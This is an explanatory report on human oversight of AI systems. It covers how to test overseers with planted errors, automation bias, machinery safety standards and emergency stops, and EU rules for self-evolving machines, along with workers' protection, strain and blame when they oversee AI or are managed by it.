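The trial needs at least 59 errors if the overseer may miss none, and 93 if one miss is allowed. An overseer who catches 98% of errors has only about a 30% chance of passing the shorter trial, so a provider that chose it would fail most of its good overseers.

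Small trials provide very little evidence of how well an overseer detects errors. If an overseer catches five errors out of five, an assessor can conclude only that their true detection rate is probably above 55%, but a provider could easily report this as "100% detection".

These calculations also require each planted error to be a separate test. Planting sixty copies of one mistake shows only how well the clerks catch that mistake. Giving ten clerks six errors each shows how the team does on average, but little about whether one clerk misses nearly everything.

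#### From 300 files to 10,000 decisions

In the trial, 20% of the recommendations were wrong. In daily work the software might be wrong 2% of the time, which is 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. If the clerk still corrected 75% of errors and overrode 10% of correct recommendations, as in the trial, the clerk would correct 150 errors and wrongly override 980 correct recommendations.

The clerk would increase the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 1,030, even though the same clerk reduced it from 60 to 39 in the trial. At these rates, checking reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than about 12% of the time. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, interprets "effective" oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By that measure, a clerk with the same test results can be effective or harmful, depending on how often the software fails.

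The clerk could do better by demanding more evidence before rejecting a recommendation. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule for the best criterion. In simplified form, the evidence should be at least β times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a correct one, where

β = (correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (harm of a false override ÷ harm of a missed error).

If both mistakes do equal harm, β is 4 in the trial and 49 in daily work. The table applies the rule to 10,000 real decisions and keeps the clerk's sensitivity at 1.96. It assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs.

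| Where the clerk draws the line | *c* | Errors corrected, of 200 | False overrides, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 0.30 | 150 | 980 |
| Best if a missed error does ten times the harm | 0.81 | 113 | 360 |
| Best if both mistakes do equal harm | 1.99 | 31 | 15 |

In the equal-harm case, this clerk can at best reduce wrong decisions from 200 to 184, and only by letting most of the software's errors through. Coaching the clerk on when to speak up cannot improve that result. The office needs to raise *d′*, most likely by putting better evidence on the screen.

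If a missed error is ten times worse than a false override, the clerk reduces total harm by about a quarter, even with the trial criterion. Sending every override to a second officer would be one way to make false overrides less harmful. That officer would review 1,130 files, of which 150 would contain a real error.

### Testing for automation bias

A missed error isn't always a sign of automation bias. The clerk may have missed some of the 15 because the files were difficult, and would have got them wrong even without the software.

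To separate the two, the office needs a comparison. It could randomly assign clerks to decide the 60 files either with the wrong recommendation or with none. If clerks get 90% right without a recommendation and 75% with one, the wrong recommendation lowers their accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Some files should also contain a problem that the software should have flagged but didn't.

According to DIN, the draft European standard includes a clause on testing for automation bias. To be useful, that clause would have to require a comparison like this one. Otherwise, a provider could submit a hit rate, or the results of a quiz on what automation bias is, as its test.

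Known errors also make automation bias easier to prove, which Laux and Ruschemeier say is hard when nobody knows the correct outcome. But the comparison shows a tendency across a group, so a court couldn't tell from it whether the clerk who stopped one claimant's payments was biased that day.

### Why daily work may look different

The 10,000-decision projection assumed that the clerk behaves the same when errors are rare, which is doubtful. A clerk who sees one error in fifty files will probably start to accept more of the system's outputs, and so correct fewer than 150 errors and make fewer than 980 false overrides. In Benk and Miller's experiment, two of the groups that saw recommendations changed their criterion within a session of 20 puzzles.

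The office could test at the real error rate, but it would need 3,000 files to include 60 errors, which would take one clerk 100 hours. A quicker compromise is to give the clerk long stretches of correct files and plant a few errors near the end, when attention has had time to fade.

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Airports partly address this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and alerts the screener to the fake afterwards. A benefits office could plant errors in the same way if it held every decision for a few hours, so that it could withdraw the planted decisions before sending any letters. AESIA advises against planting errors in live use, which is surely right for insulin doses. The risk looks acceptable for a payment that the office can hold and correct, provided it tests the withdrawal mechanism first.

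The other option is to audit real decisions. Experienced officers could decide 1,000 past files again without seeing the original outcome, and the office could compare the two sets of decisions. Because the audit takes place months later, it doesn't change how the clerks behave. But at a 2% error rate, those files would contain only about 20 errors. If the clerks had caught 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors they catch would run from 53% to 89%, so an audit of this size could detect a collapse in performance but not a modest decline.

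### Who runs the tests?

Under the AI Act, the provider will usually test its own product. Buscemi and colleagues describe two routes for showing that a high-risk system conforms. In the first, called internal control, the provider carries out the assessment. In the second, the assessment is done by a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority. Both routes require verifiable evidence.

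Article 43 of the Act requires providers to assess their own systems, a procedure called internal control, for most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers of biometric systems can do this only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. As long as neither exists for human oversight, a company selling face recognition will need a notified body to assess its system. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the assessment that the law on that product requires.

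Self-assessment meets the legal requirement for the benefits software, but in practice it is enough only if an outsider could repeat the test. A provider that chooses the files, plants the errors, recruits the clerks and marks the results can bias the outcome in its own favour at each step. It should at least set the pass mark before the trial and keep the files and raw results, so that an authority with doubts can run the test again.

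Neither route covers the deployer's staff, so a provider may pass using well-rested volunteers even if its customer's clerks have only 72 seconds per file. It would be sensible for the provider to run the main trial with people like its customers' staff and give each deployer a set of planted cases to test its own staff at their usual workload. The deployer would have to keep the answers from the clerks.

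Voluntary certification could help. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026) is a draft for organisations that want to set up such schemes for AI. A buyer could learn something about oversight from a certificate only if the scheme included a trial with people.

### When to test again

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an older, otherwise exempt system needs an assessment if its design changes significantly.

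These triggers are too coarse for oversight, because an update that would not legally count as substantial can still change which mistakes a system makes. In one of the tasks that Peh and colleagues designed, the AI made a particular mistake in nine runs out of ten. When they added six facts to the task's materials, none of which changed the work for a person, the rate fell to four in ten. It could as easily have risen. They repeat all their measurements whenever the model changes.

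Langer, Lazar and Baum do not say how often to repeat a trial. It makes sense to repeat one after a change to the model or the screen, a sharp rise in workload or staff turnover, or any serious error that an overseer missed. Repeating the full ten-hour trial every time would be expensive, and a deployer that had to do so might well delay reporting a change.

A small monthly check would take much less work. If a team normally catches 75% of planted errors and the office plants ten each month, the team will catch four or fewer by chance in only about 2% of months. If its true hit rate dropped to 50%, this would happen in 38% of months, so the office would usually notice within two or three months. It could then run the full trial to find out what had gone wrong.

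## What does oversight require where AI controls or guards machinery?

Where AI moves or guards machinery, workers' safety shouldn't depend on an overseer's attention. The manufacturer has to make the machine as safe as possible by design, and guards and automatic stops have to deal with most of the remaining danger. The overseer's job is then to catch problems that develop more slowly, such as a robot braking later than it used to.

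AI can control a machine, for example by choosing a warehouse robot's route, or guard one, for example by recognising a person in a camera image and stopping the robot. A working guard can still prevent an injury if route planning goes wrong, but a camera system that misses a person has failed as a guard.

### Where a person fits in the order of protection

ISO 12100 is the basic international standard for designing safe machines. A draft of its second edition (ISO, 2025) requires designers to reduce risk in three steps, in a fixed order.

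1. **Inherently safe design** removes a danger or makes it smaller. A designer can make a warehouse robot slower and lighter, or give it aisles that people don't use.
2. **Safeguarding** protects people from dangers that remain. A fence is a guard, and a laser scanner that stops the robot when somebody comes close is a protective device. Complementary measures such as emergency stops also belong here.
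3. **Information for use** covers warnings, working procedures and training.

A designer can't substitute the third step for the first two. The reasoning is that a robot built to move slowly stays slow, whereas safeguards can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions.

None of the steps is specifically for human oversight. Oversight equipment, such as a stop button, belongs to the second step, but the overseer's attention and skill are closer to the third. ISO tells designers to take into account the "relatively low reliability" of skill, training and organisational measures compared with proven technical ones. It also forbids using training, experience or ability in place of safer design or safeguards where those are practicable.

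This division can be awkward, as when a camera is used for remote monitoring. If a manufacturer relies on video monitoring to reduce a risk, the draft treats the video system as a safety function, meaning a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. The manufacturer must then show that the picture won't freeze unnoticed, but has no comparable way to show that the person watching won't look away.

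This order fits Article 14 of the AI Act reasonably well, which singles out risks that persist despite other measures. It also leaves useful work for the overseer, who can notice that near misses cluster at one junction, that a new shelf blocks a scanner's view, or that workers have taped over a sensor.

In a fenced robot cell, the machine should not normally restart just because its sensor no longer detects anyone. An operator has to restart it deliberately, from a place outside the cell with a view of the danger zone. The operator can still make a mistake, so the draft refers designers to extra measures for cells that a person can enter completely.

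### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. A protective stop is automatic, for example when a scanner detects a person's leg and stops the robot.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires most machines to have an emergency stop. The stop must work in every operating mode and end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. It must back up other safeguards, not replace them. Machines are exempt if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

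An emergency stop is treated as a backup because it works only if somebody sees the danger, reaches the button and presses it. A worker whose sleeve is caught in a conveyor may be unable to do any of this, and by then the other safeguards have already failed.

#### How far a robot travels

Suppose a mobile robot travels at 1.6 metres per second, and a supervisor who is already watching takes 1.5 seconds to send a stop command. The robot covers

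1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 metres

before it starts to brake. If it slows by 1 metre per second every second, a plausible figure for a loaded robot, it needs another

1.6² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1.28 metres

to stop. The total is 3.68 metres, even without any delay in the network.

An automatic stop removes most of the first part. ISO 13855, whose current edition dates from 2024, gives the method for deciding how far from a danger a protective device must act. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

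*S* = *K* × *T* + *D* + *Z*.

*K* is a person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. *T* is the total time from detection until the machine is safe. *D* allows for how far someone can reach before the device detects them, and *Z* allows for other factors, such as measurement errors. The formula has no term for a supervisor's reaction.

The standard mainly covers people approaching a machine, so for a mobile robot the designer must add the distance the robot itself travels. The table uses a response time of 0.2 seconds for the scanner and controls and omits *D* and *Z*.

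| | Supervisor stops the robot | Scanner stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel before braking | 2.40 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 1.28 m | 1.28 m |
| Distance covered by a person walking towards it | 4.96 m | 2.88 m |
| Gap needed at the start | 8.64 m | 4.48 m |

If somebody steps out three metres ahead of the robot and stands still, the scanner stops the robot 1.4 metres short of them. If only the supervisor can stop it, the robot hits the person at about 1.2 metres per second.

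A slower robot also stops in a much shorter distance. At 0.8 metres per second, it travels 1.52 metres before it stops, even when it has to wait for the supervisor. That is slightly less than the 1.60 metres it travels at full speed with an automatic stop. With the lower speed and the scanner, it travels 0.48 metres. This is a good reason to start with safer design, although a warehouse that halves its robots' speed may need more robots.

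### How often may a safeguard fail?

Safety engineers express the reliability of a safety function as a performance level, from *a* (the lowest) to *e*. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, defines each level by a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, as when a scanner still shows a green light but no longer detects a person's legs.

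| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 year |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 years |

The last column assumes that the machine runs day and night. Manufacturers calculate the figure rather than testing a scanner for a century. They use the failure rates of the parts, the share of faults that the system detects by itself, and whether a second channel takes over when the first fails.

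The standard's risk graph sets the required level according to how serious the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. For a serious injury and frequent exposure, the required level is *e* if people could hardly avoid the harm and *d* if they could avoid it under certain conditions.

The third question is whether people in the danger zone have a real chance of getting out of the way, for instance because the machine moves slowly and they can see it coming. A manufacturer could misuse it by arguing that a remote supervisor would stop the robot in time, which would let it fit a safeguard that fails up to ten times as often. An assessor should reject that argument unless somebody has measured how reliably the supervisor intervenes.

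#### Comparing a person with a safeguard

Published human error rates are usually per task, while performance levels are per hour, so nobody can compare them without knowing how often the task comes up. The conversion is

failures per hour = times per hour that someone must act × chance of error each time.

HEART, a method that the British engineer J. C. Williams published in 1986, gives typical error rates for different kinds of task. For a routine, highly practised and rapid task that takes little skill, the rate is 0.02, or one error in 50. For a fairly simple task that someone does quickly or with little attention, it is 0.09.

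Suppose a supervisor has to stop a robot once in a 40-hour week. At an error rate of 0.02, this gives

(1 ÷ 40) × 0.02 = 0.0005 failures per hour,

or one missed stop in about 50 weeks. That is five times the upper limit for level *a* and 500 times the upper limit for level *d*. HEART also multiplies the error rate by up to 11 when people are short of time, which would bring the supervisor's rate to 0.22 and the missed stops to about one in five weeks.

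HEART gives a much lower error probability, 0.0004, for a completely familiar task that an expert performs in ideal conditions with time to correct mistakes. But that figure is for tasks that come up several times an hour. At three times an hour, the expert would fail 0.0012 times per hour, more often than the ordinary supervisor in the example. The expert's rate can't reasonably apply to an emergency that happens once a year, because the expert would have had almost no practice.

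These figures are rough, because Williams's range for the routine task runs from 0.007 to 0.045 and neither end was measured on people who supervise AI. Even the lowest figure would put the supervisor 175 times above the limit for level *d*. The comparison also slightly understates the gap, because a failed scanner hurts nobody until a person enters the danger zone, whereas each failure by the supervisor happens when somebody already needs protection.

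A manufacturer should therefore not rely on a supervisor as the safeguard against a fast, serious danger. It could still rely on one for slower dangers, provided it tests how well people respond to them.

### Letting the machine stop when the person does nothing

Machinery rules do use people as part of a safeguard in one situation, when somebody has to work close to a robot with its usual protection switched off. A technician teaching a robot arm a new movement often has to stand next to it, holding a three-position switch called an enabling device. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the technician lets go or grips too hard in a panic. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, also limits the arm's speed in this mode, normally to 250 millimetres per second.

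This arrangement requires much less of a person than an emergency stop does, because the technician doesn't have to decide to stop the robot. It stops if they faint, trip or drop the switch. The Machinery Regulation applies the same idea when a machine must run with a guard open. It allows dangerous functions only in conditions of reduced risk and only under controls that need sustained action. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must also stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a set time.

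Such a switch would be hard to use for general oversight. Nobody can hold one for an eight-hour shift, and somebody who tried would soon grip it without thinking. But a designer can apply the same principle to rare, dangerous steps. Before moving a robot outside its normal zone, an AI system could wait for a technician at the machine to permit the movement, and stop when the permission lapses.

ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. The new edition sets out safety functions in more detail and incorporates earlier guidance on applications where people and robots share a space. It also treats "collaborative" as a property of the application rather than the robot, which makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can be lethal with a knife.

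In a shared space, the robot can keep its distance or limit the force of any contact. To keep its distance, it monitors how far away the person is and slows down or stops before the gap becomes too small. The calculation is similar to the warehouse robot's, with allowances for the person's movement, the robot's reaction and its braking. To limit the force of contact, the designer keeps force and pressure below levels that would injure the part of the body the robot might hit. Neither method requires a supervisor to react, but somebody has to recheck the original calculation when the robot gets a new tool or a heavier load.

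### What the Machinery Regulation asks of supervisors and learning machines

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Machines lawfully on the market by then can stay on sale.

#### Supervising autonomous mobile machinery

The 2006 directive assumed that every mobile machine had a driver. The new law adds a "supervisor", a person responsible for overseeing machinery that travels and works by itself. The supervisor watches remotely, but not constantly.

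The law allows the supervisor to use the remote link only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and send an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation calls for intervention. If the supervisory function is switched off, the machine must not be able to operate.

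The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while it carries out the supervisor's orders. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. If somebody is standing behind a robot, it should therefore not move, even when the supervisor orders it to.

For machinery, it is probably better that the supervisor can't override everything the machine does, although this may look like a weaker form of oversight than Article 14 describes. An unlimited override would let a hurried supervisor switch off the scanner to clear a robot traffic jam.

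The rule is less clear about workload. A technician supervising twenty robots could have a complete and accurate view of each one and still be unable to take it all in. The regulation's ergonomic requirements help. Designers must reduce fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking account of principles such as avoiding monitoring that needs lengthy concentration. They must also avoid overloading operators with information and make sure that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation don't lead to dangerous situations. A manufacturer whose safety case depends on someone watching a screen all day would have trouble meeting these requirements.

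#### Machines that go on learning

The regulation has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Before sale, the manufacturer has to assess the dangers that could arise from the ways it expects the machine to change. Once in use, the machine:

- must stay within its defined task and movement space;
- must not change its own settings or rules, including while it learns, if this could cause danger;
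- must be open to correction at all times, so that it remains safe;
- must allow recording of data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, with each record kept for a year.

For example, a robot arm may learn a faster way to stack boxes, but not to reach over its fence or shorten its own stopping distance. The records exist only to show authorities, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, although they could also help a safety team find out why a robot stopped late.

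Safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning need an outside assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. Such systems also need one when a manufacturer builds them into a machine, but the assessment then covers only those systems.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a detector that retrains itself in the factory, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that the manufacturer trained and then froze. Freezing a model prevents drift, but the model can still fail on an image unlike any in its training data. If frozen models fall outside the term, their makers may have an easier route to market, though devices that detect people are also on a second list with its own assessment procedures. A standard could usefully settle whether the term includes frozen models.

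### Does the AI Act still cover machinery?

The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act now apply to machinery mostly indirectly. The EU's Digital Omnibus ended the article's direct application to machinery, so the Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French organisation EUROGIP, describes the Machinery Regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

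Until standards for AI in machinery exist, a manufacturer can gain a presumption of conformity with the new machinery requirements by using harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The European standard on human oversight could therefore matter for robots.

The European Union's list of articles that the Commission must carry over includes the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, but not Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent, trained overseers with the authority to act. A manufacturer would have to build a machine that people can oversee, but nothing on the list would require a factory to appoint a competent person to oversee it. Employers' duties under workplace safety law may cover much of this, but they are less specific about AI.

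Machinery law also doesn't replace the AI Act for every AI system in a warehouse. Software that gives workers tasks based on their behaviour remains high-risk under the AI Act, even if it also directs robots. A supplier that sells both functions as one product may have to follow both laws.

The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety function". An AI system has one only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only optimises performance or adds convenience doesn't qualify. However, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. A route planner intended to save time could count if a bad route might send a robot into a crowded aisle. If an independent scanner would reliably stop the robot first, the manufacturer has a much better case that the planner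 doesn't count, which is a reason to keep the AI and the safeguard separate.

### KAN's demands

KAN, Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization, brings together employers, workers, the federal and regional governments and the statutory accident insurers. It tries to influence standards before committees finish them. Its position paper *Standardization of AI* (2025) makes several technical demands, three of which directly concern machinery.

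First, standards should treat risk as harm to people. KAN wants committees to follow ISO 12100 rather than ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management for organisations. An organisation can gain from taking a risk. A warehouse might run its robots 20% faster, accept a slightly higher chance of an accident, and still profit overall from the extra deliveries. A worker hit by a robot would share little of that gain. Under ISO 12100, extra deliveries can't offset an injury, though the standard does consider a machine's function and cost after safety.

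KAN's second demand is error control in safety functions, which means making sure that a wrong output doesn't hurt anyone. KAN also wants error avoidance, which means improving the AI, for instance by training a person detector on images of people carrying boxes, but it regards error control as essential for safety functions. The distinction matters because every improvement in accuracy leaves some errors, and a manufacturer can easily spend its whole budget on the last half a per cent of accuracy.

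KAN also wants proof that incorrect decisions by AI components can't make the whole system unsafe. If the overall risk during operation becomes too high, the system must switch to a safe state. A robot whose camera is blinded by low sun, for example, could slow to walking pace or stop. Someone has to decide in advance what risk is too high and how the system would detect it, and KAN leaves both decisions to the standards committees.

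These demands would make an overseer's job more realistic. If the robot slows down by itself when its camera is blinded, the supervisor has time to find out why. Employers and unions also agreed on the demands, which gives them some weight because the two sides often disagree in this field.

KAN asks sector committees, such as those for machinery, to wait for the general AI standards and build on them instead of writing their own AI requirements. That seemed sensible in May 2025, but the general standards are late, and legislators have since given machinery its own AI rules. Machinery committees that wait much longer may have little time before August 2028.

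### Can anyone assess an AI safeguard?

The main argument against relying on the established approach is that its methods don't fit some kinds of AI. KAN wants the aims and level of protection of existing safety standards to apply to AI, but it accepts that established methods can't yet describe and evaluate all AI processes, and that experts therefore have to decide case by case how far those methods help.

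The hourly figures for performance levels mainly describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. Engineers control software mistakes through specification, review and testing. But a neural network that recognises people has no specification of what a person looks like that a reviewer could check line by line. It may also fail consistently. If it can't recognise someone in a reflective raincoat, it may miss that person every time, and a second copy of the same network would miss them too.

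Testing alone would take an enormous number of trials. Suppose a safety committee wanted an AI detector to miss no more than one person in a million hours, the upper limit for level *d*, and that 20 people an hour cross the robot's path. The detector could then miss at most one person in 20 million. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 60 million encounters without a miss, which would take a fleet of 1,000 robots about four months of continuous running. The encounters would also have to be independent and typical of later use, and a significant update to the model would put the old results in doubt.

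ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts uses of AI by how much influence they have on a safety function. They range from AI that makes decisions inside the function to AI that can't affect safety at all. The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first. They aren't enough for the second, but developers can identify which properties the AI needs and how to demonstrate them. For the third, nobody knows how to identify those properties or demonstrate them.

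Before publication, two specialists from the German accident insurers' research institute criticised the draft in an article for KAN (2022). They pointed out that the classes depend on whether a technology can meet functional safety standards, and not on the features of the technology itself, even though the report was written because those standards do not deal with AI. They preferred the chapters on specific problems, such as the difficulty of fully evaluating deep learning systems, which are too complex for anyone to describe completely. Their criticism seems fair, because a manufacturer can learn from the classes that it has a problem, but not how to solve it.

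Because a technical report contains no requirements, ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The new specification could give assessors more definite requirements to check, but it can't provide methods that researchers haven't found.

AI still has a place in safety. A typical laser scanner sweeps a flat plane near the floor, so it may miss a person who leans into the robot's path from a raised platform. A camera with AI might detect that person. Refusing to use the camera because nobody can certify it to level *d* could leave workers less safe.

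The most sensible arrangement for now is to add the AI without letting it remove protection. The camera system may slow or stop the robot, but it can't cancel a stop that the scanner has ordered. If the AI misses somebody, the scanner still protects the worker. The manufacturer can then claim a performance level for the scanner and treat the camera as an extra benefit. This doesn't work if the AI is meant to let the robot drive on when the scanner would have stopped it, for instance because the AI has recognised the obstacle as a pallet. A mistake by the AI would then remove the protection, so the manufacturer needs the evidence that is so hard to produce.

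Even an AI that can only stop a robot may cause trouble if it stops it too often. Suppose the camera system checks for people ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. Each robot would then stop needlessly 3.6 times an hour, and a fleet of twenty would do so 72 times. If a supervisor must confirm each stop before the robot moves again, the supervisor has an average of 50 seconds for each and will soon confirm without looking. Workers may also bypass the system. ISO requires designers to consider that people may be tempted to defeat a safeguard that slows production, so a manufacturer should measure false stops as carefully as failures to detect people.

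## What do workers need when they oversee AI or are managed by it?

Workers who oversee an AI system need the skill to judge its outputs, the authority and time to reject them, and protection from punishment when they do. Workers managed by an AI system need someone else to monitor how it affects their pace, health and pay, and to change the system when it does harm. The same person can be in both positions. For example, a warehouse team leader may approve the rotas that software proposes for the pickers, while the same software ranks the team leaders by output.

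### Overseeing as a job

Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. Each of these costs money or slows work down, so some employers will document them more than they provide them.

Overseers need to know how their particular system fails and be able to do the underlying work without it. The ability to do the work can fade without practice. *Cognitive automation*, a policy brief from the EU's agency for safety and health at work (EU-OSHA), warns of "moral deskilling", in which people who no longer make moral decisions become worse at moral reasoning. A benefits officer who has confirmed software's decisions for five years might struggle to explain why one claimant deserves an exception. The agency describes this risk but doesn't measure it. An employer could guard against it at little expense by having overseers decide some cases each week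 without the software.

Overseers have authority if they can overrule the AI without a manager's consent. They also have to believe that they may use this authority. The European Ombudsman wants all AI that supports the European Commission's decisions to stay under effective human oversight, according to *European Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission’s use of*, a news item from the IOI, the international association of ombudsman offices. The Ombudsman's proposals include training staff on the systems' errors and encouraging them to depart from the systems' suggestions.

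The time an overseer needs is easy to underestimate. Suppose a trial shows that recruiters need 90 seconds per CV to catch enough errors. Two hundred CVs then take five hours. If recruiters override the AI's placement of one CV in ten and spend five minutes recording each reason, they need another hour and forty minutes. When an employer schedules time only for the reading, recruiters have to find the time for overrides themselves.

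#### Protection for people who say no

The AI Act entitles overseers to authority but gives them no specific protection if they use it. It extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which could help a recruiter who tells the authorities that oversight at work is a sham. That protection does much less for a recruiter who restores forty rejected applicants and then gets a bad appraisal.

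Workers who deal with physical danger are better protected. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work prohibits employers from disadvantaging workers who take appropriate steps against serious and imminent danger without being able to reach a superior, unless the workers were careless or negligent. A technician who stops a robot about to hit somebody could rely on this rule.

The Platform Work Directive, a 2024 EU law on app-based work such as food delivery, goes further by protecting the people who oversee a platform's automated systems from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. Someone who reinstates a wrongly suspended courier therefore has clearer protection than someone who restores a wrongly rejected job applicant, with no obvious reason for the difference.

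A product standard can't change dismissal law, but it could make it harder for managers to retaliate against workers who override an AI system. For example, it could require software to show managers only their team's total overrides by default, and to reserve individual records for audits and training.

#### The strain of watching

ISO 10075, the international standard on mental workload, uses "stress" as a neutral term for everything in the work that affects a person mentally, and "strain" for the immediate effect on that person. The same screen may therefore strain one overseer more than another.

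Among the harmful effects, the standard distinguishes fatigue from monotony, reduced vigilance and satiation (an irritable aversion to a repetitive task). Recovering from fatigue requires rest, whereas the other three usually pass soon after the task changes. A break will help a technician who has just handled forty alarms, but one who has watched twenty quiet robots for three hours may need different work more than rest.

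Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews reviewed research on sustained vigilance in 2008 and concluded that it is mentally demanding and stressful.

Under EU aviation security rules, people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review an uninterrupted flow of images for no more than 20 minutes, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. An airport that keeps its screens running all day therefore needs three screeners for every two screens. Neither ISO 10075 nor the AI Act sets a comparable limit on continuous monitoring, so an employer can count an eight-hour watch as human oversight without breaking a specific rule in either.

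#### Who takes the blame

After an accident, the blame can fall on the nearest worker, such as an overseer, even if they had little control over the system. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this worker as a "moral crumple zone", who protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

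One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and coolant escaped, but the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, because its indicator light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident. People remember that conclusion better than the commission's finding that poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room had contributed to those actions.

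In a more recent and less clear-cut case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to US accident investigators, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the crew from two operators to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator had been looking at a phone and deserved some of the blame. But Uber chose to have one person watch a car that rarely needed help, and the investigators also criticised how it supervised its operators.

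Experiments suggest that observers make this worse. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes. People blamed the car less than the human.

Employers can help investigators judge overseers more fairly by recording what the overseer could see, how long they had and how many cases they were handling. Investigators should examine these conditions before they look at who approved the decision. Sometimes the record will count against the overseer. A radiologist who had plenty of time, a clear image and full authority, but signed without looking, can fairly be blamed.

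### Control over one's own work

Occupational health researchers consider workers' control over their work important even when nothing goes wrong. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that being able to influence one's own work is fundamental to humane working conditions. On that view, AI that takes decisions away from workers can affect their health as well as the quality of the output.

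The idea goes back to the sociologist Robert Karasek, who argued in 1979 that high demands do the most damage when people have little say over how to meet them. The evidence since then is reasonably good. In 2012, Mika Kivimäki and colleagues combined 13 European studies with nearly 200,000 participants and found that people in jobs with high demands and low control had a 23% higher risk of coronary heart disease. The increase is modest, and the studies were observational, so other differences between jobs could explain part of it.

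There is less evidence on AI in particular. In a 2022 EU-OSHA survey of over 27,000 workers, about half said that digital technology determined the speed or pace of their work, and about a fifth said it reduced their autonomy. The survey covered digital tools of every kind, and it can't show that they made anyone ill. An OECD survey published in 2025 covered managers, who would have to oversee the software used to manage staff. Roughly a quarter of them worried that it did not adequately protect workers' health.

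Niehaus and colleagues' premise also implies a limit to human oversight. A manager might review every target that software sets for a packer, correct the mistakes and comply fully with Article 26, and the packer would still have no say over the pace of the work. Better oversight of the software can't give the packer the freedom to choose the order of the day's jobs, or to slow down after lunch and catch up later.

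### When software does the managing

EU-OSHA's *Artificial intelligence for worker management* covers systems that collect data on workers, their tools and their surroundings, often in real time. An AI model then makes decisions about the workers or advises a manager. Oversight has to cover different things depending on the decision.

When software **allocates tasks**, the harm often comes from how assignments add up. For example, if it gives the heaviest boxes to whoever lifts them fastest, each assignment looks efficient, but the same three people may lift several tonnes more than their colleagues every week. The overseer therefore needs to see each person's weekly load as well as the individual assignments.

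EU-OSHA warns that software that sets the pace of work can push people to skip breaks or work too fast. Monitoring may do this even without a formal target. EU-OSHA's brief on cognitive automation describes workers who push themselves harder than the job requires because they fear discipline if somebody sees them moving slowly. A manager who looks only at the official target would miss this, so somebody has to ask the workers.

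Safety-monitoring software can help workers, for example by warning them about bad posture before it injures them, a use EU-OSHA describes. But the same sensor also shows who bends slowly, and an employer could use that in an appraisal, so oversight has to cover who receives the data and for what purpose. EU-OSHA also mentions detecting stress or burnout from speech and body language. The AI Act has since banned systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, and under the Commission's guidelines that exception does not cover general stress monitoring.

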